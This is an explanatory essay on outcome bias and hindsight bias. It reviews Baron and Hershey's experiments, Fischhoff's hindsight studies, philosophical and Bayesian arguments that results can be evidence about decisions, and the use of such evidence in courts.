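# When judging decisions by their outcomes is justified: Hershey and Baron's critique

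## Good decisions, good results and two different biases

Outcome bias is the tendency to give a decision's result more weight than it deserves as evidence of how well the person chose. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), by Baron and Hershey of the University of Pennsylvania, reports the best-known experiments on it. In 1992 they published a short article on when judging by outcomes is justified.

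One of their 1988 cases concerns a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. Chest pain has forced him to give up work he enjoyed, and it interferes with travel and recreation. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The case has two versions, which differ only in whether the man lives or dies. Students who read both versions rated the physician's decision more favourably when the man lived, although they had been instructed to evaluate "the quality of thinking that went into it".

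Decision analysts, who study how people ought to choose under uncertainty, regard that difference as a mistake. Baron and Hershey quote Ward Edwards, a founder of the psychological study of decisions, who wrote in 1984 that a decision is a bet and that its evaluation "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". He called this a very familiar, elementary point. In the surgery case, the man can expect ten more years, in pain, without the operation. With it, he has a 92% chance of fifteen more years (if 70 is the life expectancy for those who survive) and an 8% chance of none, which averages 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 years. A man who dreads an early death might still refuse, so reasonable people can disagree about the choice. The physician could weigh all of this beforehand, but had no way to know whether this particular patient would survive.

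Decision quality, on this view, means how good a choice was given what the decision maker knew, or could have found out, when making it, so a physician who skipped a routine test cannot be excused for not knowing what it would have shown. The evaluator is whoever judges the decision afterwards. An outcome effect is any influence of a known result on the evaluator's judgment, justified or not. Outcome bias is the part of that effect that the evidence in the result does not justify. Reverse outcome bias is the opposite error, in which the evaluator adjusts the judgment less than the evidence justifies.

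Everyday speech blurs these distinctions. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, point out that a diner who enjoyed the fish will naturally call ordering it a good decision. "Decision" here covers the whole event, including the result, while decision analysts mean only the process of choosing. Many experiments have asked people simply to rate "the decision", so it is not fully clear which of the two they rated. The instruction about quality of thinking in the surgery case removes much of that doubt.

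Whether a result can serve as evidence depends on who knew what, so Baron and Hershey distinguish three kinds of information. Joint information is what the decision maker knows when deciding and the evaluator also knows when judging. In the surgery case, this is the man's age, his pain, the gain in life expectancy and the 8% risk of death. Judge information is what only the evaluator knows, such as whether the man lived or died. Actor information is what only the decision maker knew. The surgery case is meant to have none, since the evaluator has everything relevant that the physician had, so the man's death gives no reason to suspect that the physician had seen further signs of trouble. In a real hospital, the physician would have examined the man, looked at his scans and perhaps heard how the surgical team had been doing lately. An outsider who learned only the basic facts and the death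 might then reasonably wonder whether something in those scans pointed to trouble.

### Hindsight bias

A person who learns of the death may also come to believe that it was likely all along. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate, once a result is known, how probable or predictable it was beforehand. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, give the example of a voter who in August 2008 puts Barack Obama's chance of winning the presidency at 60% and after the election thinks that it had been at least 80%. Hindsight bias is an error about a probability, whereas outcome bias is an error about the merit of a choice, and a person can commit either without the other. An evaluator who accepts that the risk of surgery was 8% but condemns the physician because the patient died shows only outcome bias. An evaluator who decides after the death that the risk must have been 30% shows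 hindsight bias, and may then reason sensibly from that wrong number to condemn the physician.

The standard experiment dates from 1975 and formed part of Baruch Fischhoff's doctoral work; a medical journal later reprinted the paper as a classic, Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He gave students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and listed four ways it could have ended. A "Before" group read only the passage. Four "After" groups read the passage plus one sentence reporting an ending as the true one, a different ending for each group, so that three of the four groups received a false report. Everyone then estimated the probability of all four endings in the light of the passage. For the Gurkha war, with 20 English-speaking students in each group, the mean estimates were these:

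| Ending | Before group | Group that read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six such experiments on four events. Reporting an ending raised its judged probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. One such fact was the remark that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British won rated its importance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who read that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.11.

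The rise alone does not prove an error, because the After groups were meant to use a passage that included the ending. Fischhoff tested the bias more directly in two further experiments. In one, he told students the ending and asked them to answer as they would have without it. They still rated the reported ending 9.2 points higher than the Before group did. In the other, he asked students who knew the ending to guess the answers of students who did not, and the gap was 8.7 points. The uninformed groups' answers are the correct answers to these questions. In *Hindsight bias*, a later introduction to this work, Fischhoff described his contribution as tasks that separate the bias from what people can genuinely learn from knowing about an event.

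Attempts to repeat the 1975 study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, from 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures, one of them from 2025. The case for hindsight bias does not depend on that one study, though, as Roese and Vohs counted more than 800 papers on the bias.

### Two routes from a result to an evaluation

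Baron and Hershey drew the relation between the two biases as a diagram with two paths from the result to the evaluation. On the first path, the result changes the evaluator's estimate of how probable it was, and the new estimate changes the evaluation. For example, an evaluator might reason that because the man died, the operation must have been riskier than it looked, and so the physician was reckless. Hindsight bias can distort evaluations in this way. On the second path, the result affects the evaluation directly while the probability stays fixed. The evaluator accepts that the risk was 8% but still concludes from the man's death that the physician chose badly. To isolate this direct effect, Baron and Hershey told their subjects the probabilities. They thought it likely that hindsight bias distorts evaluations too, but noted that nobody had yet shown it.

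Blank and colleagues later looked for both paths outside the laboratory. About two weeks after the 2012 London Olympics, they asked 123 people in Britain and 159 in Germany to rate, on four-point scales, how well the Games had gone, how foreseeable that had been, and how good the International Olympic Committee's 2005 decision to choose London was. With foreseeability held constant, people who rated the Games one point higher rated the decision about 0.6 of a point higher on average. Those who rated a good result one point more foreseeable rated the decision 0.15 of a point higher in Britain and 0.23 higher in Germany. The indirect path, from success through foreseeability to the decision rating, was close to zero in both countries.

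So opinions of the Games and impressions of foreseeability seem to matter separately. This evidence is weaker than an experiment's, because people who like London may praise both the Games and the choice of host. The study also had no group that answered before the Games, so it cannot show that anyone exaggerated how foreseeable they were.

### When a changed probability is sound learning

Revising a probability after the event is often right. Baron and Hershey use the example of drawing a red card from a deck whose mix of red and black is unknown. Someone who began by treating every mix as equally likely should now put the chance of red on the next draw, after returning the first card, at about two thirds instead of one half. A red card from an ordinary, well-shuffled deck gives no reason to revise the estimate. Hindsight bias is an error about the earlier estimate. Even with the unknown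 deck, the reasonable estimate before the first draw was one half, whatever card came up.

Fischhoff similarly conceded in 1975 that a judge who had seen four indistinguishable wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas, could properly raise the probability of a Gurkha victory after learning that they had won another. Roese and Vohs distinguish between using new information to guide later decisions and using it to judge earlier ones. A new X-ray that shows a tumour should guide a patient's treatment from now on, but it does not show that her first physician should have spotted the tumour on an earlier film that looks fine to the unaided eye.

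Some philosophers think this line is too sharp. In 2019 Brian Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, argued that learning of an event should often change one's view of what the earlier evidence supported. Write S for the degree, between 0 and 1, to which a decision maker's evidence supported some hypothesis H. On one of his two definitions, an evaluator shows hindsight bias when the expected value of S is higher given that H is true:

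E(S | H) > E(S)

This definition counts a shift of any size, whereas the usual one covers only overestimation, so the disagreement is partly, but not entirely, about words. Hedden's first argument is that evaluators rarely have all the evidence. Jurors in a derailment case may read expert testimony and a safety board's warning about the track, but they have not seen what a long-time railway employee saw. Since evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, the derailment gives them some reason to think that the evidence they lack pointed towards a derailment. In Baron and Hershey's terms, this is an inference about actor information.

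His other argument applies even when the evaluator has all the evidence, because people can be unsure what the evidence supports. Suppose an analyst cannot remember which of two formulas is correct. One gives a 0.999 probability that a person exposed to a chemical will get a rare cancer, and the other gives 0.001. The analyst has no way to choose between them, so the expected value of S is 0.5. If the person then gets the cancer, the first formula is almost certainly the right one, and the expected value rises to about 0.998, even though the original evidence has not changed. Bronfman, in *Rationality in Hindsight*, reaches a similar conclusion by treating claims about what it was rational to expect as hypotheses, which a surprising event can count against.

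One objection is that a perfect reasoner would already know what the evidence supports. Hedden doubts this, because even a flawless reasoner may have reason to suspect she has made a mistake, for instance after learning that someone put a drug that distorts reasoning in her coffee. He adds that even if the objection holds, imperfect reasoners should still shift.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *only fools avoid hindsight bias*, extends the argument to one's own past opinions. It argues that someone who is unsure how confident they were that an event would occur, and who thinks their confidence tends to track the truth, should raise their estimate of that confidence on learning that the event occurred. Commenters objected that a forecaster who gave a number in 2022 should report that number, because revising it makes the forecaster look better and prevents any check on accuracy. They are right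 about numbers on record, but the argument has more force for opinions that nobody wrote down. The post grants that the shift is not rational for people who are certain of their earlier judgment, as when they had clear evidence of the objective probabilities, and an evaluator who has read that 8% of patients die has such evidence.

The main published reply to Hedden, *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024), argues that psychologists often recognise his principles already and build them into their designs. Baron and Hershey, for example, granted that results can reveal actor information and then removed it from their experiments. They also observed that Fischhoff's experiments contained no actor information, because the other students had only the passage. This answers Hedden's first argument for those experiments, but not his second. A student who trusted the report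 and thought that classmates' guesses lean towards the truth had some reason to expect higher guesses for the reported outcome. Because most of the reports were false, she would then be wrong even though her reasoning was sound. The 1975 figures do not show how much of the 8.7 points such reasoning could justify.

Hedden accepts that people may shift their views further than they should, and Hughes argues in *Evidence and Bias* that people may systematically give too much weight to what an event reveals about the earlier evidence. The disagreement is therefore about the size of the shift. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) attributes the problem to people's failure to realise how far an event has changed their view. An evaluator who knowingly revises a view for a stated reason does not make that mistake.

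Outcome effects raise the same difficulty. In 1984 the psychologist Dan Zakay found that managers counted good results among their criteria for judging other managers' decisions. Baron and Hershey thought this perfectly reasonable when the decision maker knew things that the evaluator did not. Wittlin's *Hindsight Evidence* describes a harder case, which divided the judges. A police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat, and a search found no weapon. Most of the judges held that the jury should not learn this, because the officer had not known it at the time. The dissenters thought it could help the jury judge how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer's account. On their reasoning, jurors who thought worse of the shooting after hearing that the man was unarmed would not necessarily have made an error.

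## The argument that results are evidence about decisions

The dissenting judges in the shooting case used the missing weapon as a clue to how the driver had moved, which they could not observe. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, made a general case for this kind of inference. The legal scholar and economist Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, quotes their central claim that when the decision maker has, or ought to have, more information than the evaluator, "outcome can be a valid, albeit imperfect, indicator of decision quality". They repeat the claim in their 1995 rejoinder to Lipshitz (1995), who in *Judgment by Outcomes* took them to be saying that research on judging decisions by their outcomes had failed to show that it is a bias.

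Baron and Hershey had already made the main step of this argument in their 1988 paper. An evaluator who does not know how probable the decision maker thought a result was may reasonably assume a higher probability if the result occurred than if it did not. That assumption changes what the evaluator believes about the actor information, and so changes the evaluation. In the extreme case, where the evaluator knows only the result, Baron and Hershey thought it reasonable to start from the hypothesis that a disaster such as a space-shuttle accident came from a badly made decision. The words "or ought to have" in the 1992 claim also cover people who never looked for the warning signs.

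### How far one result should move an evaluator

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how strong such an inference can be. It is a general rule, and legal scholars have since applied it to this problem. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 50% chance is odds of 1, and a 75% chance is odds of 3. For a decision that may be good or bad, the rule is:

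odds(good, given the result) = odds(good) × P(result | good) / P(result | bad)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the decision was good divided by its probability if the decision was bad. A ratio above 1 raises the probability that the decision was good, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all decisions of some kind are good, and that good ones succeed 80% of the time and bad ones 50% of the time. Out of 200 such decisions, 80 of the 100 good ones and 50 of the 100 bad ones succeed, for a total of 130 successes. If an evaluator learns only that a decision succeeded, the probability that it was good is 80/130, or about 62%. Only 20 of the 70 failures came from good decisions, so a failure lowers the probability to about 29%. The formula gives the same answers,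 with likelihood ratios of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for a success and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for a failure.

A single result is therefore weak evidence in this example. An evaluator who called every successful decision good would be wrong 38% of the time. A track record is more informative, because the ratios multiply. If someone makes ten decisions of the same quality and eight succeed, the odds that the decisions were good become 1.6⁸ × 0.4² ≈ 6.9, a probability of about 87%. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the results are independent given the decisions' quality. Ten investments that all rose with the same market provide little more evidence than one.

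A failure changed the evaluator's estimate more than a success did, but only because success was the normal result. If good decisions succeeded 50% of the time and bad ones 20%, a success would raise the probability of a good decision to 71% and a failure would lower it only to 38%. Baron and Hershey remarked that we do not usually appoint commissions of inquiry to study policies that turned out well. That is a sensible way to save effort when policies normally work, but when they are long shots, the successes may deserve more of the attention.

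The size of a result also affects how strong it is as evidence. Wittlin imagines three advisers whose clients each asked for a safe investment. One investment loses 2% of its value, another 40% and another 99%. Competent advisers often lose clients a little money, so the 2% loss is only weak evidence against the adviser. Even careless advisers rarely lose almost everything, so she suggests the 99% loss may point to fraud.

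### What the result is evidence of

A result can be evidence of what the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey discuss a 1981 experiment by Mitchell and Kalb, in which nurses read about another nurse who had left a bed railing down. Those who read that the patient fell out of bed gave different estimates of how likely a fall had been than those who read other versions. Hindsight bias may explain the difference, but a fall also suggests that the patient was drowsy or restless, which the nurse on the ward, unlike the readers, could have seen.

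Sanchirico breaks this inference into two steps. First, the accident raises the evaluator's estimate of how dangerous the situation was. Second, if the decision maker was in a position to know the danger, that higher estimate should also raise the evaluator's estimate of how dangerous the decision maker believed the situation to be. He illustrates this with two urns of 100 balls, one with 75 red and 25 black, the other with 25 red and 75 black. The experimenter picks an urn by tossing a coin and privately shows one group a ball drawn from it. That group should think the urn is 75% likely to be the mostly red one if the ball is red, and 25% likely if it is black. The experimenter then puts the ball back and draws a red ball in front of both this group and a second one. The second group has to estimate how likely the first group thought the mostly red urn was before this public draw.

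The red ball raises the second group's own probability for the mostly red urn from 50% to 75%. The probability that the first group privately saw a red ball therefore rises from 50% to 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%, so the second group should now think it more likely that the first group already suspected a mostly red urn. But the second group's average estimate of the first group's earlier confidence should rise only from 50% to 0.625 × 75% + 0.375 × 25%, or about 56%. If people in the second group assumed that the first group had been 75% confident, as they themselves now are, they would be right to raise their estimate but would raise it about four times as much as they should.

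A result can also be evidence of how well someone chose when the evaluator has the same facts but cannot judge the reasoning directly. A patient who looks at her own scans may not know whether her surgeon read them correctly, but her recovery is some evidence that he did. Wittlin makes a similar point about a woman accused of assault who says she acted in self-defence because the man's face and posture led her to believe he was about to stab her. Even if the jurors have a photograph of that moment, they may be worse at reading it than someone who was there. Whether the man had a knife can help them decide if her reading was reasonable.

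Skill in carrying out a decision is separate from the quality of the decision. A physician may be right to recommend an operation even if the patient dies because the surgeon's hand slips. An evaluator who knows about the slip has little reason to blame the recommendation. An evaluator who does not know about it must suspect both the choice and its execution, so the death is weaker evidence about either. Someone looking for a surgeon may not care about the difference, since a good surgeon needs both judgment and steady hands, but it matters a great deal to someone judging whether the operation was a good idea.

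### When the result adds nothing

The inference fails when the evaluator already knows the options, the odds and the stakes as the decision maker knew them. In the bypass case, the patient had an 8% chance of dying whether the decision to operate was wise or foolish. The likelihood ratio is 0.08/0.08 = 1, so his death doesn't change the odds that the decision was wise. Wittlin gives the example of a father who takes half of his children's money to a casino and bets it all on black at roulette, with a 52.6% chance of losing. A juror has to decide whether a prudent guardian would take that risk, and the result of the spin is irrelevant to that question.

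Sanchirico names two other situations in which the argument fails. If the decision maker could not have known about the danger, an accident may show that the danger was real without showing anything about what the decision maker believed. And if the evaluator can find out everything the decision maker knew by other means, that information is a better guide than the result. For Sanchirico, the argument therefore applies only when the decision maker may have been able to know about the danger and may now be unable or unwilling to tell all. Baron and Hershey likewise thought results most useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators. They also noted that a result does not show how much the decision maker valued each possible outcome.

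The argument also assumes that good decisions succeed more often than bad ones. Wittlin describes a treatment that costs $1,000,000 and has a 25% chance of saving a patient's life, and another that costs $50,000 and has a 15% chance. Suppose the cheaper treatment is the right choice because the money saved would do more good elsewhere. An evaluator who learned only that the patient survived should think it less likely that the hospital chose correctly, since the likelihood ratio is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. Unless "success" includes everything the decision was supposed to achieve, taking costs into account, a success can be evidence of a bad decision.

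### Lipshitz's reply

Lipshitz, who had published an experiment on judgment by outcomes in 1989, objected that Hershey and Baron's criticism rests on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent". An example of the ordinary fallacy is to reason that if it rained, the street is wet, and the street is wet, so it rained, when someone may have washed the street. The corresponding argument about decisions would be that bad decisions usually lead to bad results, this result was bad, and so the decision was probably bad.

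That argument is invalid because it ignores how often good decisions fail and how common bad decisions are, both of which Bayes' rule takes into account. If the success rates are as before but 90% of decisions are good, the odds that a decision is good are 9 to 1 before the outcome is known and 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 to 1 after a failure. There is still a 78% chance that the decision was good. An evaluator who concludes from the failure that it was probably bad makes the mistake that Lipshitz describes.

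But the failure does support a weaker conclusion. It has raised the probability of a bad decision from 10% to 22%, and it would raise any starting probability other than 0 or 100%, provided that bad decisions fail more often than good ones. That is enough to make a result a "valid, albeit imperfect" indicator. It is also enough to support the criticism of the research. If a failure is any evidence of a bad decision, a sensible evaluator will rate failed decisions somewhat lower, so a difference in ratings does not by itself establish a bias. The charge of fallacy therefore does not succeed against the quoted claim, though it remains a fair warning to anyone who treats a bad result as proof of a bad decision.

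Lipshitz also objected that researchers can study judgment by outcomes without settling whether it is a bias, and he was right about this. Companies promote and dismiss people partly on results. Whether or not the practice is rational, it is useful to know when they do this, how much weight they give results, and what beliefs are behind it. Accounting researchers have partly taken this approach. In *The outcome effect*, Mertins, Salbador and Long (2013) review the field under a neutral name and examine how the causes of the effect work, separately and together. But they also ask how evaluators can use the relevant information in a result without using the result inappropriately. Answering that requires a standard for which uses are appropriate, which is the problem that Hershey and Baron raised.

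### Results as evidence in court

Courts constantly face this problem because lawsuits usually begin after something has gone wrong. Wittlin uses the term "hindsight evidence" for a result that a party offers as proof of an earlier risk or of the quality of an earlier decision. She uses the likelihood ratio to test whether such evidence is relevant. It is relevant when the result is more probable under one side's account of the facts than under the other's. It is irrelevant when the facts are settled and jurors only have to judge whether the conduct was acceptable, as in the roulette case.

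On this test she sides with the dissenters in the shooting case, *Sherrod v. Berry*. The jury, which heard that Ronald Sherrod was unarmed, awarded his father more than $1.6 million. In 1988 a federal appeals court overturned the verdict because the jury had heard that evidence. The officer had said that Sherrod reached quickly into his coat, as if for a weapon. Wittlin argues that a man with no weapon is more likely to have reached slowly and casually, so the failure to find one counts against the officer's account. It does not prove that the officer lied, and it would add little if there were a clear video of the movement. She also finds the courts inconsistent. When a civilian kills someone and claims self-defence, American courts have for over a century let juries hear that the victim was unarmed, though the question is much the same. She suspects that deference to the police explains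 the difference.

The law sometimes accepts a result as almost all the evidence needed to prove negligence. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", a jury may infer negligence from an accident of a kind that ordinarily happens through negligence, without proof of any particular careless act. Courts have applied it to sponges left inside surgical patients and to cars that ran off empty roads. Suppose that one surgical team in 100 is careless, that careless teams leave a sponge behind in one operation in 100, and that careful teams do so in one in 100,000. In ten million operations, careless teams leave 1,000 sponges and careful teams leave 99, so the probability that a careless team left any given sponge is 91%. Now suppose that heart attacks after surgery are twice as common with careless teams. A heart attack raises the probability of carelessness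 only from 1% to about 2%, although it may do the patient far more harm than a sponge. The sponge is strong evidence that the team operated carelessly, but it isn't evidence about whether the patient needed the operation.

The heart-attack example depends heavily on the probability of negligence the jury starts with. Judge Richard Posner and the legal scholar Edward Cheng have argued that an unbiased civil court should start from even odds. The same heart attack would then raise the probability of negligence to 67%, enough to win a civil suit. Wittlin thinks that a court seeking the truth should start from the actual rate of wrongdoing, as far as jurors can judge it, and then adjust upward for the injury. Her approach is closer to Bayes' rule, because a court that starts from even odds credits the plaintiff with evidence that nobody has produced.

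Jurors may still use results incorrectly. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, people had to decide whether a city should pay an operator to watch a drawbridge in winter, in case debris collected under it and caused a flood. Of those deciding before any flood, 24% thought the precaution necessary. Among mock jurors who learned that the flood had happened, 57% said the city should have taken it. Scholars often cite this as evidence of hindsight bias. Sanchirico points out that the city had built the bridge and run it for several months, so jurors could reasonably suppose that it knew more than they did about debris. Some of the 33-point gap may therefore be justified, but the experiment does not measure how much. He also raises the possibility, without testing it, that jurors make too little allowance for what a defendant probably knew. If so, hindsight bias may partly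 offset that error, and a reform that removed only the bias would make verdicts worse.

American judges may keep relevant evidence from a jury when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs the evidence's value. Wittlin would have them exclude evidence of a result when the case is close, the result is weak evidence and bias is likely to change jurors' votes. Otherwise she would usually admit it, partly because a defendant who faces a damaging result has a reason to produce better evidence of what happened.

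### Should a rational court ignore the result?

Pelled (2023), in *The skewing effect of outcome evidence*, disagrees. He argues that even jurors who update their beliefs perfectly should disregard the result in most cases, because the law regulates conduct mainly to reduce risk. People adjust their conduct to the verdicts they expect, and a court that reasons from accidents will tend to overestimate how carelessly a defendant behaved.

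Correct reasoning can have this effect. Suppose half the drivers on a road keep to the speed limit and half exceed it, speeding doubles the chance of an accident, and skid marks correctly indicate whether a driver was speeding 60% of the time. A court that goes by the marks alone wrongly blames 40% of the law-abiding drivers who have accidents and wrongly clears 40% of the speeders. A court that also counts the accident starts from odds of 2 to 1 that the driver was speeding. Even when the marks indicate that the driver kept to the limit, the odds of speeding are still 2 × 0.4/0.6, or 4 to 3, so the court finds against every driver. It is right in 67% of cases instead of 60%, but all of its mistakes fall on people who obeyed the law.

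Pelled worries that people who expect a court to overestimate their fault may take more care than the law intended. He makes an exception where the result could count in the defendant's favour as well as against. He makes another where people would otherwise take too little care, because the added threat of liability may correct that. Where a court cannot avoid knowing about the accident, he would adjust the legal standard.

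Pelled's argument is a serious objection to Wittlin's proposal, because the most accurate verdict in each case may not be the best policy. It does not count against Hershey and Baron, whose claim concerns what an evaluator may infer. Pelled accepts that inference, since the distortion he describes arises only because an accident is evidence of speeding. There can also be policy reasons to consider results. Baron and Hershey suggested in 1988 that punishing people more severely for worse consequences might set clearer precedents, even when the court knows exactly what the defendants knew. A court with that policy could fine an unlucky driver more than a lucky one while holding that both had driven equally badly.

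## Experiments that tell the evaluator everything

If Hershey and Baron are right, an experiment that finds higher ratings after good results shows a bias only if the evaluator can learn nothing about the decision from the result, so that the likelihood ratio is 1. Baron and Hershey designed their 1988 experiments to meet this condition by stating the probabilities and telling subjects that the decision maker had no other relevant information.

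Other studies of the period did not give readers all the relevant information. In Mitchell and Kalb's 1981 study of a nurse who left a bed railing down, a fall could be a clue to the patient's condition. The result also affected how responsible readers thought the nurse was. Mitchell and Kalb argued that this effect did not depend on readers treating the result as a clue, because among readers who had learned of the same result, those who thought it more probable did not reliably assign more responsibility. Baron and Hershey replied that "responsibility" need not refer only to the quality of a decision. A nurse may have to answer for a fall on her ward even if leaving the railing down was reasonable.

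Lipshitz (1989), in *Either a medal or a corporal*, asked officers of the Israel Defense Forces to evaluate four versions of one military case. The decision maker either obeys his orders or disobeys them to take the appropriate action, and each choice succeeds in one version and fails in another. The officers rated decisions as more justified, and the thinking behind them as better, when they succeeded than when the same decisions failed. But an officer who disobeys orders relies on his own reading of the situation, and unless the evaluators knew everything he could see, success was some evidence that he had read it correctly. The evaluators also had to weigh obedience against good sense, and Lipshitz found that their expectations of the role influenced their judgments. The officers did judge by outcomes, but it is hard to say what an unbiased rating would have been.

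### The 1988 experiments

The bypass case comes from Baron and Hershey's first experiment. Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Seven pairs of cases differed only in whether the treatment succeeded, and on average the students rated the successful version 0.70 points higher. When the physician chose the bypass, the mean rating was 0.85 if the man lived and −0.05 if he died. The students gave both versions the same rating in 46% of the pairs. Many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the design probably understated the effect.

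In some versions the patient made the decision himself, which gave the students less reason to suspect special medical knowledge. They still rated decisions higher when they succeeded, but by 0.48 points, compared with 0.80 when the physician decided. Baron and Hershey also asked the last eight students whether they ought to take results into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had not taken results into account, but all four had rated successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

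In a second experiment, with 41 students, Baron and Hershey tested a possible reason why outcomes affect ratings of decisions. A death may make people think of the risks of surgery, and a recovery may make them think of the benefits, even though both were equally relevant before the operation. The students rated each decision from −30 to 30 and then rated the importance of arguments on each side. When a physician had chosen surgery, students gave more weight to the arguments for it, relative to those against it, if the operation succeeded. This did not happen when the patient chose, or in cases about a cancer test, although students still rated decisions higher after successes in those cases. Baron and Hershey could not explain the discrepancy, and concluded that attention to different arguments was at most part of the explanation.

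Medical decisions are rarely as simple as these cases, and the students may have found the simplicity implausible. The third experiment therefore used gambles. Forty students read that a fair roulette wheel determined every chance result and that the person choosing had no more relevant information than they did. In one case, a man can take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and will learn how the gamble turned out even if he declines it. The mean ratings, again from −30 to 30, were these:

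| The man's choice | Result of the gamble | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | He wins $300 | 7.5 |
| Gamble | He wins nothing | −6.5 |
| $200 for certain | He would have won $300 | 9.3 |
| $200 for certain | He would have won nothing | 15.1 |

Across all the gambles in the experiment, a win raised the rating of a risky choice by 9.9 points. When the person had declined the riskier option, the rating was 5.0 points higher if that option would have paid nothing. In the last two rows of the table, the man ends up with $200 either way, so pleasure at his winnings cannot explain the difference. The effect of a win was about twice as large as the effect of successful surgery on the same scale in the second experiment, though the cases differ too much for an exact comparison. If suspicion about hidden medical facts had caused the whole effect in the hospital cases, the gambles should have shown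 no effect.

In a pilot study, subjects had mentioned surgical skill as a reason to consider the result when predicting a physician's competence. To remove this reason, the fourth experiment described physicians who made the decision but never carried out the procedure and had no control over who did. Twenty-nine students rated the decisions and also predicted each physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, as if to help patients choose a doctor. Baron and Hershey then asked whether results ought to count. The 29 students exclude four people who said yes for both ratings, and the competence analysis excludes four more who said yes or were doubtful about competence. Success still raised ratings of the decision by 2.9 points and of competence by 3.4 points. These effects are small, and 62% of the paired competence ratings were identical, but the remaining students were departing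 from a standard they accepted.

In these four experiments, each student saw the same decision with different results, which may have led them to think the result was supposed to matter. In the fifth, 111 students in Baron's class on thinking and decision making each saw only one version. They imagined that another student was choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them, and that a red card would win each of them $20. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and the second was a "mystery deck" of unknown composition. The other student tried one deck and then the other, and either won both times or lost both times. Before and after learning the results, the subjects said whether they would let the student make two more choices for them, at prices ranging from receiving $5 to paying $5.

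When the student began with the mystery deck, the loser actually made the better second choice. A red card from an unknown deck makes red more likely on the next draw, so a winner should stay with that deck, while a loser should switch to the ordinary one. Both switched. These were the changes in the subjects' willingness to let the student decide:

| Order of decks | Result | More willing | Less willing | No change |
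|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery, then ordinary | Won twice | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Mystery, then ordinary | Lost twice | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Ordinary, then mystery | Won twice | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Ordinary, then mystery | Lost twice | 2 | 8 | 16 |

Most subjects did not change their answers, but 38 of the 44 who changed theirs moved towards a winner or away from a loser. When the mystery deck came first, a subject who overlooked what the first card showed had no reason to prefer either student, and one who noticed it should have preferred the loser. Only one person who showed the bias mentioned the result as a reason, writing that the student "still beat the odds".

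### A larger replication

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom read one version. On the scale from −3 to 3, the physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, and the patient's scored 1.76 and 0.90. These gaps are 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. In 1988 the same versions had differed by only 0.90 and 0.25 points, but those students could remember their earlier ratings and repeat them. The new participants also had to answer whether the operation had succeeded before they could rate the decision, which Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge may have drawn attention to the result.

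The 2023 participants also disagreed with the Pennsylvania students about whether they should take the outcome into account. Aiyer and colleagues asked them to answer on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), and the average was above 4 in every group. Only 44 people answered 1 or 2, and even they rated successes 0.75 points higher than failures. That gap is 0.64 standard deviations, though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08.

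The majority's answer is not necessarily an admission of bias. The scenario leaves open whether the physician knew more than the reader, and the rating question refers to "the decision" without mentioning the quality of thinking. People who took the decision to include its result, or who assumed that the physician had seen more than a short summary, could consistently say that results should count. The replication is therefore strong evidence of an outcome effect in this case, but weaker evidence about how much of that effect is bias. The 44 people who said results should not count provide better evidence on that point than the other 648.

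The participants' written explanations also fit the idea that a bad result draws attention to objections. Among those who read that the physician had made the decision, 45 raised ethical concerns, many of them that the patient should have had the choice. Twenty-nine of the 45 had read that the operation failed and 16 that it succeeded, even though the patient's right to decide was the same in both versions.

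### Punishing bad luck

In *Understanding Outcome Bias*, Brownback and Kuhn (2019) replaced the written cases with a game for real money. One player, the principal, wins $6 if a simulated six-sided die lands on one of her winning numbers. She starts with one winning number, and another player, the agent, can buy her up to four more at 50 cents each. After seeing how many he bought and how the die landed, she can reduce his earnings by up to $4, paying 25 cents for each dollar deducted. An agent who buys two numbers has given her a 50% chance of winning, regardless of how the die lands. Players had to pass a quiz on the procedure before they began.

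The 33 principals who saw everything punished agents $0.67 less after a win than after a loss when the number of purchases was the same. Each number an agent bought reduced the punishment by only $0.36, so a lucky roll was worth nearly two purchases, or 1.4 standard deviations of effort. Among other principals, who had to choose the punishment before they saw the roll, each purchase reduced it by $0.57, which suggests that knowing the result made principals respond less to effort. The difference between the two groups falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

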